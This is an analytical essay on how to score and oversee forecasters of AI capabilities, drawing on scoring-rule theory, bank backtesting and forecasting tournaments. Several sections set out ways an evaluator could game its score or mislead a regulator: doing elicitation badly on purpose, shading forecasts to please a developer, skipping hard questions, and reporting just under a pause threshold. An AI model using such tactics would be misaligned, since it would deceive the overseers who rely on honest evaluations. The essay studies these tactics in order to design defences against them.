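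In practice both evaluators will be wrong. In *Foresight Arena*, a project for scoring AI forecasters against market prices, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) show that the variance of the gap is then 4q(1 − q) times the squared distance between the two forecasts. The d in the formula therefore becomes the sum of the two errors, with overestimates counted as positive and underestimates as negative. If the truth is 30%, it takes 58 questions to separate evaluators who say 40% and 50%, but 520 to separate those who say 20% and 50%. No number of questions will separate 20% from 40%, since they are equally wrong. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov advise against drawing conclusions about rankings from fewer than 140 resolved forecasts.

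Rankings of many forecasters are even less reliable. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while some of the many weaker ones happened to err in the direction of the outcomes and so scored higher. Aldous cautions that his model leaves out the tendency of real forecasters to err in the same direction because they share evidence. But a regulator who gives a contract to whoever tops a table of evaluators would run a similar risk of choosing a less accurate one.

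### Why twenty questions can count as two

The main difficulty is that the formula assumes the 520 questions are independent. If a new model is stronger than everyone expected, it will probably pass both the hacking test and the biology test, and an evaluator who thought both unlikely will be wrong twice for the same reason. Writing that many questions is less difficult. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses language models to write and settle questions at scale.

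Let m be the number of questions about one release, and let ρ be the correlation between any two answers. The variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers, so the questions carry the information of

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding questions hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. A thousand questions about the same release would still be worth only two.

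The number of model generations therefore sets the limit. At 1.9 independent questions per release, it takes about 270 releases to detect an error of 0.1, which is 45 years at six relevant releases a year. Detecting an error of 0.2 takes about 68 releases, or 11 years.

Measured correlations between benchmarks are higher than 0.5. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank all models in the same order. Even benchmarks from different categories had a median of 0.68. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations.

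These figures overstate the problem because they partly reflect newer models being better at almost everything. Evaluators already expect that, so only the correlation between surprises should count. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch itself warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations. Zhu cites Kearns's analysis of an older public leaderboard, in which removing the effect of model scale lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Turning scores into yes/no answers lowers the correlation further. If two scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the answers to "will it pass?" correlate at only about 0.33 when the pass mark is in the middle. Twenty questions would then provide as much information as nearly three independent ones. However, developers adopt each other's methods, so successive releases are not fully independent.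 Two or three independent questions per release seems a fair estimate.

The calculation also assumes that the weaker evaluator errs in the same direction on every question. Suppose it instead overrates the new model on ten tests and underrates it on ten others. A surprisingly strong release helps half of its forecasts and hurts the other half, so the shared surprise cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 questions are worth 40 independent ones (20/(1 − 0.5)), and 13 releases are enough to detect an error of 0.1. One could learn fairly soon whether an evaluator knows which abilities will improve most, but it takes much longer to learn whether it generally expects too little progress, which is the more dangerous fault and the more common one in published forecasts so far.

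### Counting exceeded bounds

If 97.5% upper bounds like METR's for OpenAI's models are sound, one result in forty should exceed its bound. With ten independent bounds, there is a 78% chance (0.975¹⁰) that no result exceeds its bound, a 20% chance that exactly one does, and about a 2.5% chance that two or more do.

A regulator might therefore treat one exceedance as bad luck and two as a warning. This rule rarely flags careful evaluators, but it also misses many careless ones. If results exceed an evaluator's bounds at a true rate of 10%, four times the intended rate, the evaluator still has a 74% chance of no more than one exceedance in ten forecasts. At a true rate of 20%, the chance is 38%.

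A record with no exceedances is also weak evidence. If none of an evaluator's ten bounds is exceeded, that rules out only a true exceedance rate above 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 2.5% would take 119 bounds with no exceedances. All these figures assume that the bounds are independent. If the ten bounds concern ten models from the same half-year, a single advance that spreads through the industry could push results past most of them together.

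### Getting more from a short record

Small withheld tests like those Chan proposed are the quickest way to get more data. The evaluator has usually tested the model already, so the model's general strength is less of a surprise and the answers should be less correlated. If the correlation falls to 0.05, 40 withheld tasks provide about as much information as 14 independent questions, and ten models would be enough to detect an error of 0.2. However, somebody has to write and check 40 new tasks for each model. Also, the scores measure how well the evaluator understands the present model rather than how well it foresees the next one.

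Each result reveals more about an evaluator's skill if the evaluator forecasts a whole distribution instead of answering a yes/no question. Suppose results follow a bell curve and the evaluator's only mistake is to centre it too low. A yes/no question with an even chance of either answer keeps 64% of the information in the exact result. A question with a 10% chance of "yes" keeps 34%, and a check on whether the result exceeded a 97.5% bound keeps only 14%, so ten exact results are about as informative as 70 such checks. However, the judge needs a precise measurement to score the exact result, and METR does not claim to have one for time horizons above 16 hours. Scoring forecasts of several quantities together is also harder than it looks. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) assesses scoring rules by their statistical power, meaning how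 often they can distinguish a wrong forecast from the truth with a limited number of outcomes. Organisers could test scoring rules this way before choosing one.

Evaluators should also answer identical questions, because much of the luck then affects both and cancels out. In the example with forecasts of 30% and 40%, using separate sets of questions would raise the requirement from 520 shared questions to about 2,600 for each evaluator, even if both sets were equally difficult. An evaluator who works inside a company still knows things that others don't, so the comparison partly measures access. Having everyone forecast from the same evidence would avoid this, but the insider's knowledge would go unused.

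An institute could pool the forecasts of all its staff and teams into one record, which would cover more outcomes if the teams answer different questions. If 50 employees answer the same question, there is still only one outcome, although their average forecast will score at least as well as the employees do on average. A pooled record could also hide poor forecasts in biology behind good ones in hacking, and the people who made the forecasts may have left the institute.

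Since results arrive slowly, a regulator will want to check the scores after every release. If it repeats an ordinary 5% test each time, it will eventually find a difference that isn't there. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* develops intervals for the average difference in scores that remain valid however often the regulator checks, without assumptions about how the outcomes are distributed. At any given date, these intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

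### How bank supervisors use a record

Bank supervisors work with similarly weak evidence, and they use it to set a safety margin without ranking the banks. Many banks calculate their own value-at-risk, the trading loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The capital they must hold against such losses depends on their risk models' figures, multiplied by a safety factor. Backtesting compares each day's value-at-risk with that day's result. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set international rules for counting exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded the value-at-risk. With 250 trading days in a year, a sound model should have two or three exceptions.

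| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Chance for a sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 11% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% |

The rules have three zones because no single cut-off works well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 11% of the sound ones and still accept 44% of those whose bounds hold on only 98% of days. In the yellow zone, the multiplier rises unless the bank can demonstrate that its model is sound. The Basle Committee acknowledged that such a test can show little, but preferred a clear if imperfect rule to pure judgement.

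Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the bound held 98% of the time instead of the intended 99%. On a bell curve, the 99% point is about 1.14 times as far from the centre as the 98% point, so the supervisor raises the multiplier by about that ratio, from 3 to 3.40, to restore the intended protection.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the version in force since 2023, calls the middle zone amber. Its multiplier starts at 1.50 and rises in nearly the same proportions as in the earlier version. A day also counts as an exception if its result or value-at-risk is unavailable. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions to its 99% bound in a year, or more than 30 to its 97.5% bound, must calculate its capital requirements with a standard formula instead of its own model.

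### A wider margin for evaluators

A regulator could adjust an evaluator's bounds in the same way. Suppose an evaluator's central forecast for a successor's time horizon is 5 hours and its 97.5% bound is 20 hours, two doublings higher. On a bell curve measured in doublings, a 97.5% bound should be 1.96 standard deviations above the centre. If results exceeded two of the evaluator's last ten bounds, those bounds appear to be 80% bounds, which are only 0.84 standard deviations above the centre. To restore the intended protection, the regulator would multiply the margin by 1.96/0.84, or 2.33, which gives 4.7 doublings and a bound of about 126 hours.

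Two exceedances are too little evidence for such a large change. A more cautious regulator could start by trusting the stated level, as though the evaluator had already set 40 bounds and had one exceeded. Adding the actual record gives three exceedances in 50 bounds, or 6%. The margin then grows by a factor of 1.26, and the bound becomes 29 hours.

| Exceedances in ten bounds | Bound using only the record | Bound with 40 assumed earlier bounds |
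|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | 20 hours (unchanged) |
| 1 | 42 hours | 24 hours |
| 2 | 126 hours | 29 hours |
| 3 | 890 hours | 35 hours |

If stronger safeguards become compulsory when the bound passes 25 hours, two exceedances would trigger them but one would not. The assumption of 40 earlier bounds is a policy choice. A regulator who assumed only 20 would get a bound of 36 hours after two exceedances.

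The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains how to set the zones for other sample sizes. The amber zone begins at the smallest number of exceedances for which a sound model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. The red zone begins where that chance reaches 99.99%. With ten 97.5% bounds, amber would start at one exceedance and red at three, so 22% of sound evaluators would fall outside the green zone, about twice the rate for banks. This seems tolerable as long as a single exceedance has only minor consequences, such as a written explanation and an increase from 20 to 24 hours.

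The scheme would work much more slowly than it does for banks. A bank gets 250 results a year, while an evaluator who sets a bound for one developer every six months needs five years to get ten. Covering five developers helps, but if their results have a correlation of 0.5, collecting the equivalent of ten independent bounds still takes three years. By then the evaluator may have changed its tests and methods, as METR did within months of publishing its bound. Asking for an 80% bound as well would help, because it keeps 49% of the information about a misplaced centre instead of 14%.

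The rule on missing data would also be useful when a developer shelves a model and withholds the results. The regulator could count the missing result as an exceedance when setting the margin for that developer's next model. It should not count against the evaluator's record, because the developer made the decision to withhold the results.

Evaluators will sometimes blame an exceedance on a breakthrough that nobody could have foreseen. Banks can make a similar argument when markets change abruptly and one cause produces many exceptions, but the Basle Committee wanted supervisors to accept it only in the most extraordinary circumstances. There is good reason to be at least as strict with AI evaluators, because the next model will probably benefit from the same breakthrough. The margin should therefore widen even though the evaluator may not be at fault for missing it.

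## How could an evaluator earn a good score without being accurate or honest?

A long record helps only if a good score is hard to get without knowledge. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best by reporting its honest probability, provided it cares only about its expected score and cannot affect the outcome. McCarthy explicitly assumed the second condition in 1956, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) observes that most later work has assumed it too. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI evaluators. They may affect the outcome, because some run the tests whose results they forecast and developers act on their warnings. They may also care about more than their score, because they usually need a developer's goodwill to get access to its models.

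### Weak elicitation

Suppose an evaluator thinks that three months of serious elicitation would give a model a 30% chance of passing a hacking test. If it does the work and forecasts 30%, it expects a Brier score of 0.21. If it does the work badly, so that the chance falls to 5%, and forecasts 5%, it expects a score of 0.05. Doing the work badly takes less effort and earns a better (lower) expected score, but it leads the developer to think the model is weaker than it is. The evaluator's forecasts would still look well calibrated, because events given 5% would happen about 5% of the time.

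Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied the general problem in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. In one of their examples, a company lets employees bet on whether a product will be released successfully, which may give some of them a reason to sabotage the release. They worked out which proper scoring rules are "principal-aligned", meaning that they never reward a forecaster for acting against the interests of the person who pays.

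The idea is easiest to see with a bonus that depends on the outcome but not on the forecast. Suppose the organisers deduct k times the Brier score from the evaluator's fee and add a bonus A if the model passes. The honest forecast is still the best one, because the forecast has no effect on the bonus. An honest evaluator expects the fee to change by

Aq − kq(1 − q)

where q is the model's chance of passing. If A equals k, this comes to kq², which rises with q, so the evaluator gains by giving the model the best chance it can. With k at $100,000, serious work adds $9,000 to the expected fee and careless work adds $250. Without the bonus, serious work would have cost the evaluator $21,000 and careless work $4,750. A bonus smaller than k isn't enough, since an evaluator who had forecast 0% would still lose money if the model passed.

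Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, reach a similar solution for programmers who predict when they will finish a task. A programmer can work more slowly than necessary but not faster than their best. Elicitation is similar, except that a dishonest team can also inflate the result by training the model on the test tasks. The bonus would reward that too, so somebody has to keep the tasks secret and inspect the work.

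Bonuses also get expensive when many forecasters can affect the result. If ten institutes both help with the elicitation and forecast its outcome, each needs a bonus, because any of them might hold back a useful technique. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of an aligned scheme relative to an unprotected one grows in proportion to the number of participants.

A simpler remedy is to have one team forecast and another elicit. The elicitation team gets the bonus A for a pass, and the forecasting team loses k times its Brier score. The two teams could still collude. Bacon and colleagues describe a manager who predicts a late finish and a worker who slows down to match, so both score well. In the elicitation case, the teams' combined pay follows the formula above, so they gain nothing by colluding if A is at least k. But if A is only half of k and the chance of a pass with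 honest elicitation is 30%, they could ensure a failure, forecast 0% and end up $6,000 better off together.

Separation also loses information, because the people working on a model often know best how much more they could get it to do. The organisers could ask them for a forecast too, before the work starts, as long as they receive the full bonus. A second team costs money and gives more people access to a sensitive model, but that seems reasonable for a question on which a release depends.

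### Forecasts that change the outcome

An evaluator who never touches the model can still affect the result, because a warning may lead the developer to delay the successor or train it differently. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses "performative" predictions, meaning those that change the probability of the event they predict.

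Suppose the chance that a successor passes a hacking test this year is 40% if the evaluator forecasts 0%, and falls steadily to zero as the forecast rises to 100%. A forecast of p produces an actual chance of 0.4(1 − p). Only one forecast, about 28.6%, equals the chance it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point and treat it as the honest answer. But a forecast of 33.3% gets a slightly better expected Brier score, 0.200 instead of 0.204. It lowers the actual chance to 26.7%, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and this improves the score by more than overstating the chance worsens it.

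Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score, has cases like this, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. They also show that, for a yes/no question under the Brier score, the gap between the report and the actual chance is at most the strength of the effect multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In the example, this limit is 0.4 × 16.7, or 6.7 percentage points, which equals the gap.

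Some forecasts are self-fulfilling. In one example, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest, because each would produce the probability it states. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The newspaper therefore does best by avoiding 60%, and it scores equally well with 10% or 90%, even though the public might care a great deal which of those it picks. A confident forecast that some capability is within reach could likewise persuade developers to pursue it.

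For yes/no questions, special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to a fixed point, but the stakes have to vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues mention paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half, and they prove that every rule with a tight enough guarantee has this flaw. With three or more outcomes, no rule gives an arbitrarily tight guarantee, which is a problem for forecasts of a whole distribution of time horizons. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) proposes a simple class of rules that don't reward manipulation, in a model that includes audits of the experts.

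A sealed forecast has no such effect, since nobody can react to a number they haven't seen, but it also can't inform decisions made before it is unsealed. One compromise is to seal the forecasts on most questions, judge the evaluator on those, and publish only the forecasts that somebody needs in order to act.

### Questions that a decision leaves unanswered

A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release would want forecasts of what will happen if it is released and if it isn't, but only the forecast for whichever case occurs can be checked against what happened.

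Suppose an evaluator believes that the chance of a serious incident within a year is 20% with a release and 1% without. Its expected Brier score is 0.16 if the regulator allows the release and 0.01 if the regulator blocks it. The evaluator can get the release blocked by claiming that the chance with a release is 90%, and nobody will ever score that false claim. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes this as an incentive to steer the decision-maker towards the most predictable action. An evaluator could do this without intending to deceive, if it has learned that good scores tend to follow strong warnings.

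A regulator can ask an expert for less than the probability of each result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results. A payment rule can get the expert to honestly recommend the best action and say how good its results will be on average, but it can't also elicit the probability of each result. To pay this way, the regulator must also put a value on every outcome, including the worst ones.

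Another remedy is to sometimes decide at random. If the regulator allows a release 1% of the time regardless of the forecasts, and multiplies the scores from those cases by 100, evaluators score best by forecasting honestly for both branches. This works for choosing between two advertisements, but a regulator should not release a model it believes to be dangerous to keep its forecasters honest.

Hudson proposes competition instead. Two evaluators forecast both branches, and each receives its own score minus the other's. If they know the same things and both answer honestly, the expected difference is zero whichever action the regulator takes, so neither gains by steering the regulator towards the easier question. But two evaluators are unlikely to be equally well informed when one works inside the company and the other doesn't. It is easier to ask about things the decision doesn't affect,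 such as a finished model's result on a hacking test, which the developer can run whether or not it releases the model.

### Pleasing the developer

So far the evaluator has cared only about its score. Suppose that it also benefits from reporting low danger, perhaps through future contracts, continued access or the company's goodwill. Let b be the value of reporting 0% instead of 100%, with the benefit growing steadily in between, and let k be the payment at stake in the Brier score. The evaluator receives

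−k(p − y)² + b(1 − p)

If it believes the probability is q, its expected payment is highest when

p = q − b/(2k)

With b at 0.2k, reports are 10 percentage points too low, except that any danger the evaluator puts at 10% or less is reported as 0%. If the evaluator instead benefits from alarm, for example because its donors worry about AI, b is negative and the reports are too high by the same formula.

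To hold the bias to one percentage point, k must be 50 times b. If the developer's goodwill is worth $1 million in this sense, the evaluator must have $50 million at stake on the score, and an honest evaluator who puts the probability at 30% should expect to lose $10.5 million of it. No nonprofit could accept such terms. Reducing b is far cheaper. A regulator or a common fund can pay the evaluators, and access and publication rights can be fixed before anyone sees the results. However, somebody has to finance the fund, and developers lose some say over who enters their offices.

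The size of the bias also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the best report p for a belief q satisfies p = q − (b/k)p(1 − p), so the bias shrinks near 0% and 100%. Suppose an evaluator whose belief is 50% would report about 40% under either rule. With the same stakes, an evaluator whose belief is 10% would report about 7% under the logarithmic score and 0% under the Brier score. To offset the bias with a heavier penalty for missed dangers, the regulator would have to know b.

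### Contests and reputation

Public money often goes to whoever ranks first. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show that this can reward exaggerated forecasts. Suppose one evaluator believes that a capability will appear with probability 80%, and its rival believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first evaluator wins only if the capability doesn't appear. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the capability appears, which raises its chance of winning, by its own estimate, from 20% to 80%.

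Some competitors do think like this. The winner of a 2017 college basketball contest on Kaggle, a data science platform, explained that he had modelled both the games and what other contestants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 other players. A forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them, and 17.3% of the time by distorting two of them. After about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

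Adding more events to a contest doesn't always remove the problem. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that, however many events there are, the best forecaster can have a reason to hedge with more moderate probabilities, much as a team that is ahead plays safe. They also show that two contestants will be roughly truthful if each is unsure enough about the outcomes and about how good the other is.

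Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with fixed rules and a single winner can make honesty strictly the best policy, so they propose a lottery. Each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organisers then adjust that chance by 1/n times the difference between the contestant's score and the average score of the others. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose two evaluators forecast 30% and 50% for an event that doesn't happen. They score 0.91 and 0.75, so their chances of winning are 58% and 42%. Each evaluator maximises its expected chance of winning by reporting honestly, because that chance is itself a proper score.

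The drawback is that the prize often goes to the wrong evaluator, because no contestant's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 20% in a field of ten. A second version holds one lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. In the long run it almost surely picks the best forecaster, but it needs many independent questions, and model releases don't provide them. Neither version can use the logarithmic score, because that score has no limit. If the organisers can afford it, they should pay every evaluator according to its own score instead of picking a winner.

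Evaluators also compete for reputation, which can pull forecasts the other way. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compare a theory in which forecasters try to look well informed with one in which they enter a contest. Forecasters who want to look well informed shade their forecasts towards what everybody already expected if the audience takes forecasts at face value. An evaluator whose own evidence suggests a time horizon of 35 hours might say 25, because the trend points to 20 and a wild miss would be embarrassing. An audience that understands this will correct for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasts are then no longer shaded but become imprecise, so they leave out some of what the forecaster knows. In a winner-take-all contest, they find that forecasts differ from each other too much. A regulator who sees a cluster of similar forecasts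 therefore can't assume that the evaluators reached them independently, and an evaluator who makes a bold outlying forecast may only be trying to stand out.

Any ranking also discourages evaluators from helping each other, which is a particular concern in safety work. An evaluator who finds a better way to elicit hacking ability gives up an advantage by publishing it. Sempere and Lawsen looked at the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus and found that eight of them commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money. Scoring a whole group together removes the motive to withhold help, but the score is then little help in judging any one member.

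### A popular score that was not proper

A platform's scoring rule can also be flawed. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, but in 2021 it averaged the score over the days a question was open and multiplied the average by the share of those days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the resulting rule was not proper, because some questions close early.

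In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, and the question stays open for the rest of the year while the forecaster says 0%. If the event happens, the forecast p from the first two weeks makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, those two weeks are only 2/52 of the score. The expected score is therefore

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²

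which is lowest at about 74%. An honest forecast of 10% expects a score of 0.081 and a forecast of 74% expects 0.026, where lower is better. With a long enough question and a short enough first period, a forecaster who believes 1% should enter nearly 100%.

The question "Will a model pass this test by the end of the year?" has the same form, because it closes as soon as a model passes. Evaluators who tried to maximize such a score would issue warnings early and withdraw them later, and a regulator might mistake this for caution.

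The remedy is to divide by the number of days the question was meant to stay open, so that questions that close early count for less. Metaculus did this and found that it confused new users. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem during a forecasting programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted to keep the rule.

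### Choosing easy questions

An evaluator that can choose its questions can protect its score without distorting any forecast. Suppose its average Brier score is 0.16. Even if it knows the exact probability q of an event, answering will worsen its expected average whenever q is between 20% and 80%, because its expected score on that question, q(1 − q), is then above 0.16. Sempere and Lawsen prove this, and also that some forecasts are certain to worsen the average. For this evaluator, those are forecasts between 40% and 60%, which score worse than 0.16 whatever happens. An evaluator that cares about its score will therefore skip the uncertain questions, which are the ones on which a regulator most needs advice.

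Measuring each forecaster against the average of the others and adding up the differences creates the opposite problem. Anyone who copies the consensus forecast will score at least as well as the average forecaster, so forecasters can gain by answering every question without thinking about any of them. One of the two researchers, who was among the top 50 on Metaculus at the time, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months this way. An organisation could also enter several teams and use the weak ones to lower the average against which its strong one is measured.

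The organisers can require every evaluator to answer every question, though this forces biologists to forecast hacking tests. Under a milder rule, the organisers fill in the consensus forecast wherever an evaluator has given none. An evaluator then gains nothing by copying the consensus, and still loses by skipping a question on which it knows better than the others. For this to work, the organisers have to choose the questions and register all forecasts in advance. Otherwise an evaluator can make forecasts privately and publish only the ones that came true.

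### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A regulator that required only good calibration, instead of ranking evaluators, could still approve one who knows nothing about the events being forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that such a forecaster can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever the outcomes.

In one simple method from later work, the evaluator uses only round numbers, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and keeps a running total of the error for each. It looks for two neighbouring numbers that have been wrong in opposite directions. Suppose events have followed its 40% forecasts too often and its 50% forecasts too rarely. It then picks between 40% and 50% at random, choosing each with a probability proportional to the size of the other's accumulated error. If the event happens, choosing 40% increases the error at 40%, while choosing 50% reduces the error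 at 50%. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With these odds the two effects almost cancel on average, whatever happens, so neither error can grow quickly. After enough questions, the stated probabilities match the frequencies to within about the spacing of the numbers, even if the evaluator has never looked at an AI model.

These forecasts would still do badly on discrimination, but Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that a large class of tests, however clever, cannot reliably catch ignorant forecasters. Suppose a test uses one forecaster's predictions and the outcomes, and anyone who knows the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass at least 95% of the time. The proof treats the test as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster knew how the opponent chose,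 it could report the true probabilities and pass. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, then implies that a single randomised strategy does just as well against every opponent.

The theorem doesn't cover a fixed pass mark, such as an average Brier score below 0.15, because even a perfectly informed evaluator would fail it if the true probabilities were near 50%. A regulator who tests evaluators one at a time must therefore accept either a test that an ignorant evaluator can pass or one that a knowledgeable evaluator may fail.

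Testing evaluators against each other avoids this choice. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a comparison can identify that expert, unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good. For each question, the judge takes the probability each expert gave to what happened and divides the second expert's by the first's. The judge then multiplies these ratios across questions. Suppose the truth is 30%, the first expert says 30% and the second says 50%. The ratio is 1.67 if the event happens and 0.71 if it doesn't, which averages 1. Because the average is always 1 when the first expert's probabilities are correct, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Over many questions, the product tends towards zero if the second expert keeps making errors of this size.

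The logarithm of that product is the difference between the two experts' total logarithmic scores, so ordinary score comparisons already have this protection. The guarantee assumes that somebody knows the true probabilities, which no AI evaluator does. If all the evaluators are partly wrong, the comparison finds the one closest to the true probabilities, but only after a great many questions. These theorems give more reason to distrust certificates of good calibration than to suspect fraud, because the tricks need long records and AI evaluators have short ones.

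### Tying pauses to forecasts

All these pressures grow when a forecast can stop a project. One contributor to Anthropic's 2024 estimates opposed making a pause depend on them, partly because this could distort the estimates. The arithmetic supports his concern, especially if the rule has a sharp cut-off. Suppose that the developer must pause at a forecast of 10% or more, and that avoiding a pause is worth 0.2k to the evaluator. When this benefit grew steadily as the forecast fell, it produced a bias of 10 points. With a cut-off, an evaluator who believes the probability is q and reports just under 10% lowers their expected score by about k(q − 0.1)². This loss is less than 0.2k for any belief up to about 55%, so an evaluator who thinks the danger more likely than not could still gain by reporting 9.9%.

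Small distortions near the cut-off are penalized even less. Moving a forecast from 12% to just under 10% worsens the expected score by only 0.0004k. By the formula for comparing two evaluators, detecting that difference would take about 6,500 independent questions.

Separating the people who forecast from the people who decide would deal with the most serious part of the objection. Forecasters who work for somebody else and own no shares in the developer have little to gain from avoiding a pause. But they may still care about the decision itself. Someone who believes that a pause would prevent a disaster may gladly accept a bad Brier score to bring about the pause, and people with strong views on AI risk are likely to be overrepresented among those who want the job. A forecast can also still change the outcome. If a warning halts the training of the successor, nobody will learn whether the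 warning was right.

Both remaining problems get smaller if a forecast leads to more testing instead of a pause. Suppose a forecast of 10% or more requires the developer to pay an outside team for another month of elicitation, and the results determine whether the developer must pause. An evaluator then has less to gain by deliberately forecasting too high or too low, and the extra work also resolves the forecast. Evaluators could still avoid being scored by always forecasting 9%. To prevent this, the regulator could order the same work after one low forecast in ten, chosen at random, and give those scores ten times the weight. This is the same remedy as releasing models at random, but its drawback is an occasional month of unnecessary testing.

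## Do people who forecast well on settled questions also forecast well on distant or different ones?

An evaluator who has honestly earned a good score did so on questions that could be settled within a few months or years. That skill may or may not carry over to the target question, such as the probability of a catastrophe. This is an empirical matter, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI testing.

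### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The closest to a direct test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. One aim was to find out whether accuracy on short-term questions correlates with particular beliefs about long-term risks. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about dangers up to 2100, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

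The two groups disagreed widely about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. (A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.)

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results. Three of these are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

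| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each group is scored as a single forecaster, the experts' average logarithmic score is 1.55 and the superforecasters' is 2.60, where lower is better. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Language models improved faster than expected, and this affected all four rows, so the rows are not independent evidence.

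The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median expert had predicted 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. An expert's good record may partly reflect an expectation of rapid change that happened to be right for the period, and an AI evaluator's record from the past few years could have the same weakness.

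Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

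Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change forecast but not the trend. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about whether skill beyond a simple baseline carries over to long-run questions, because few individuals showed such skill on the short-run ones.

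### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.15, which would rule out a strong relationship between measured accuracy and beliefs about risk.

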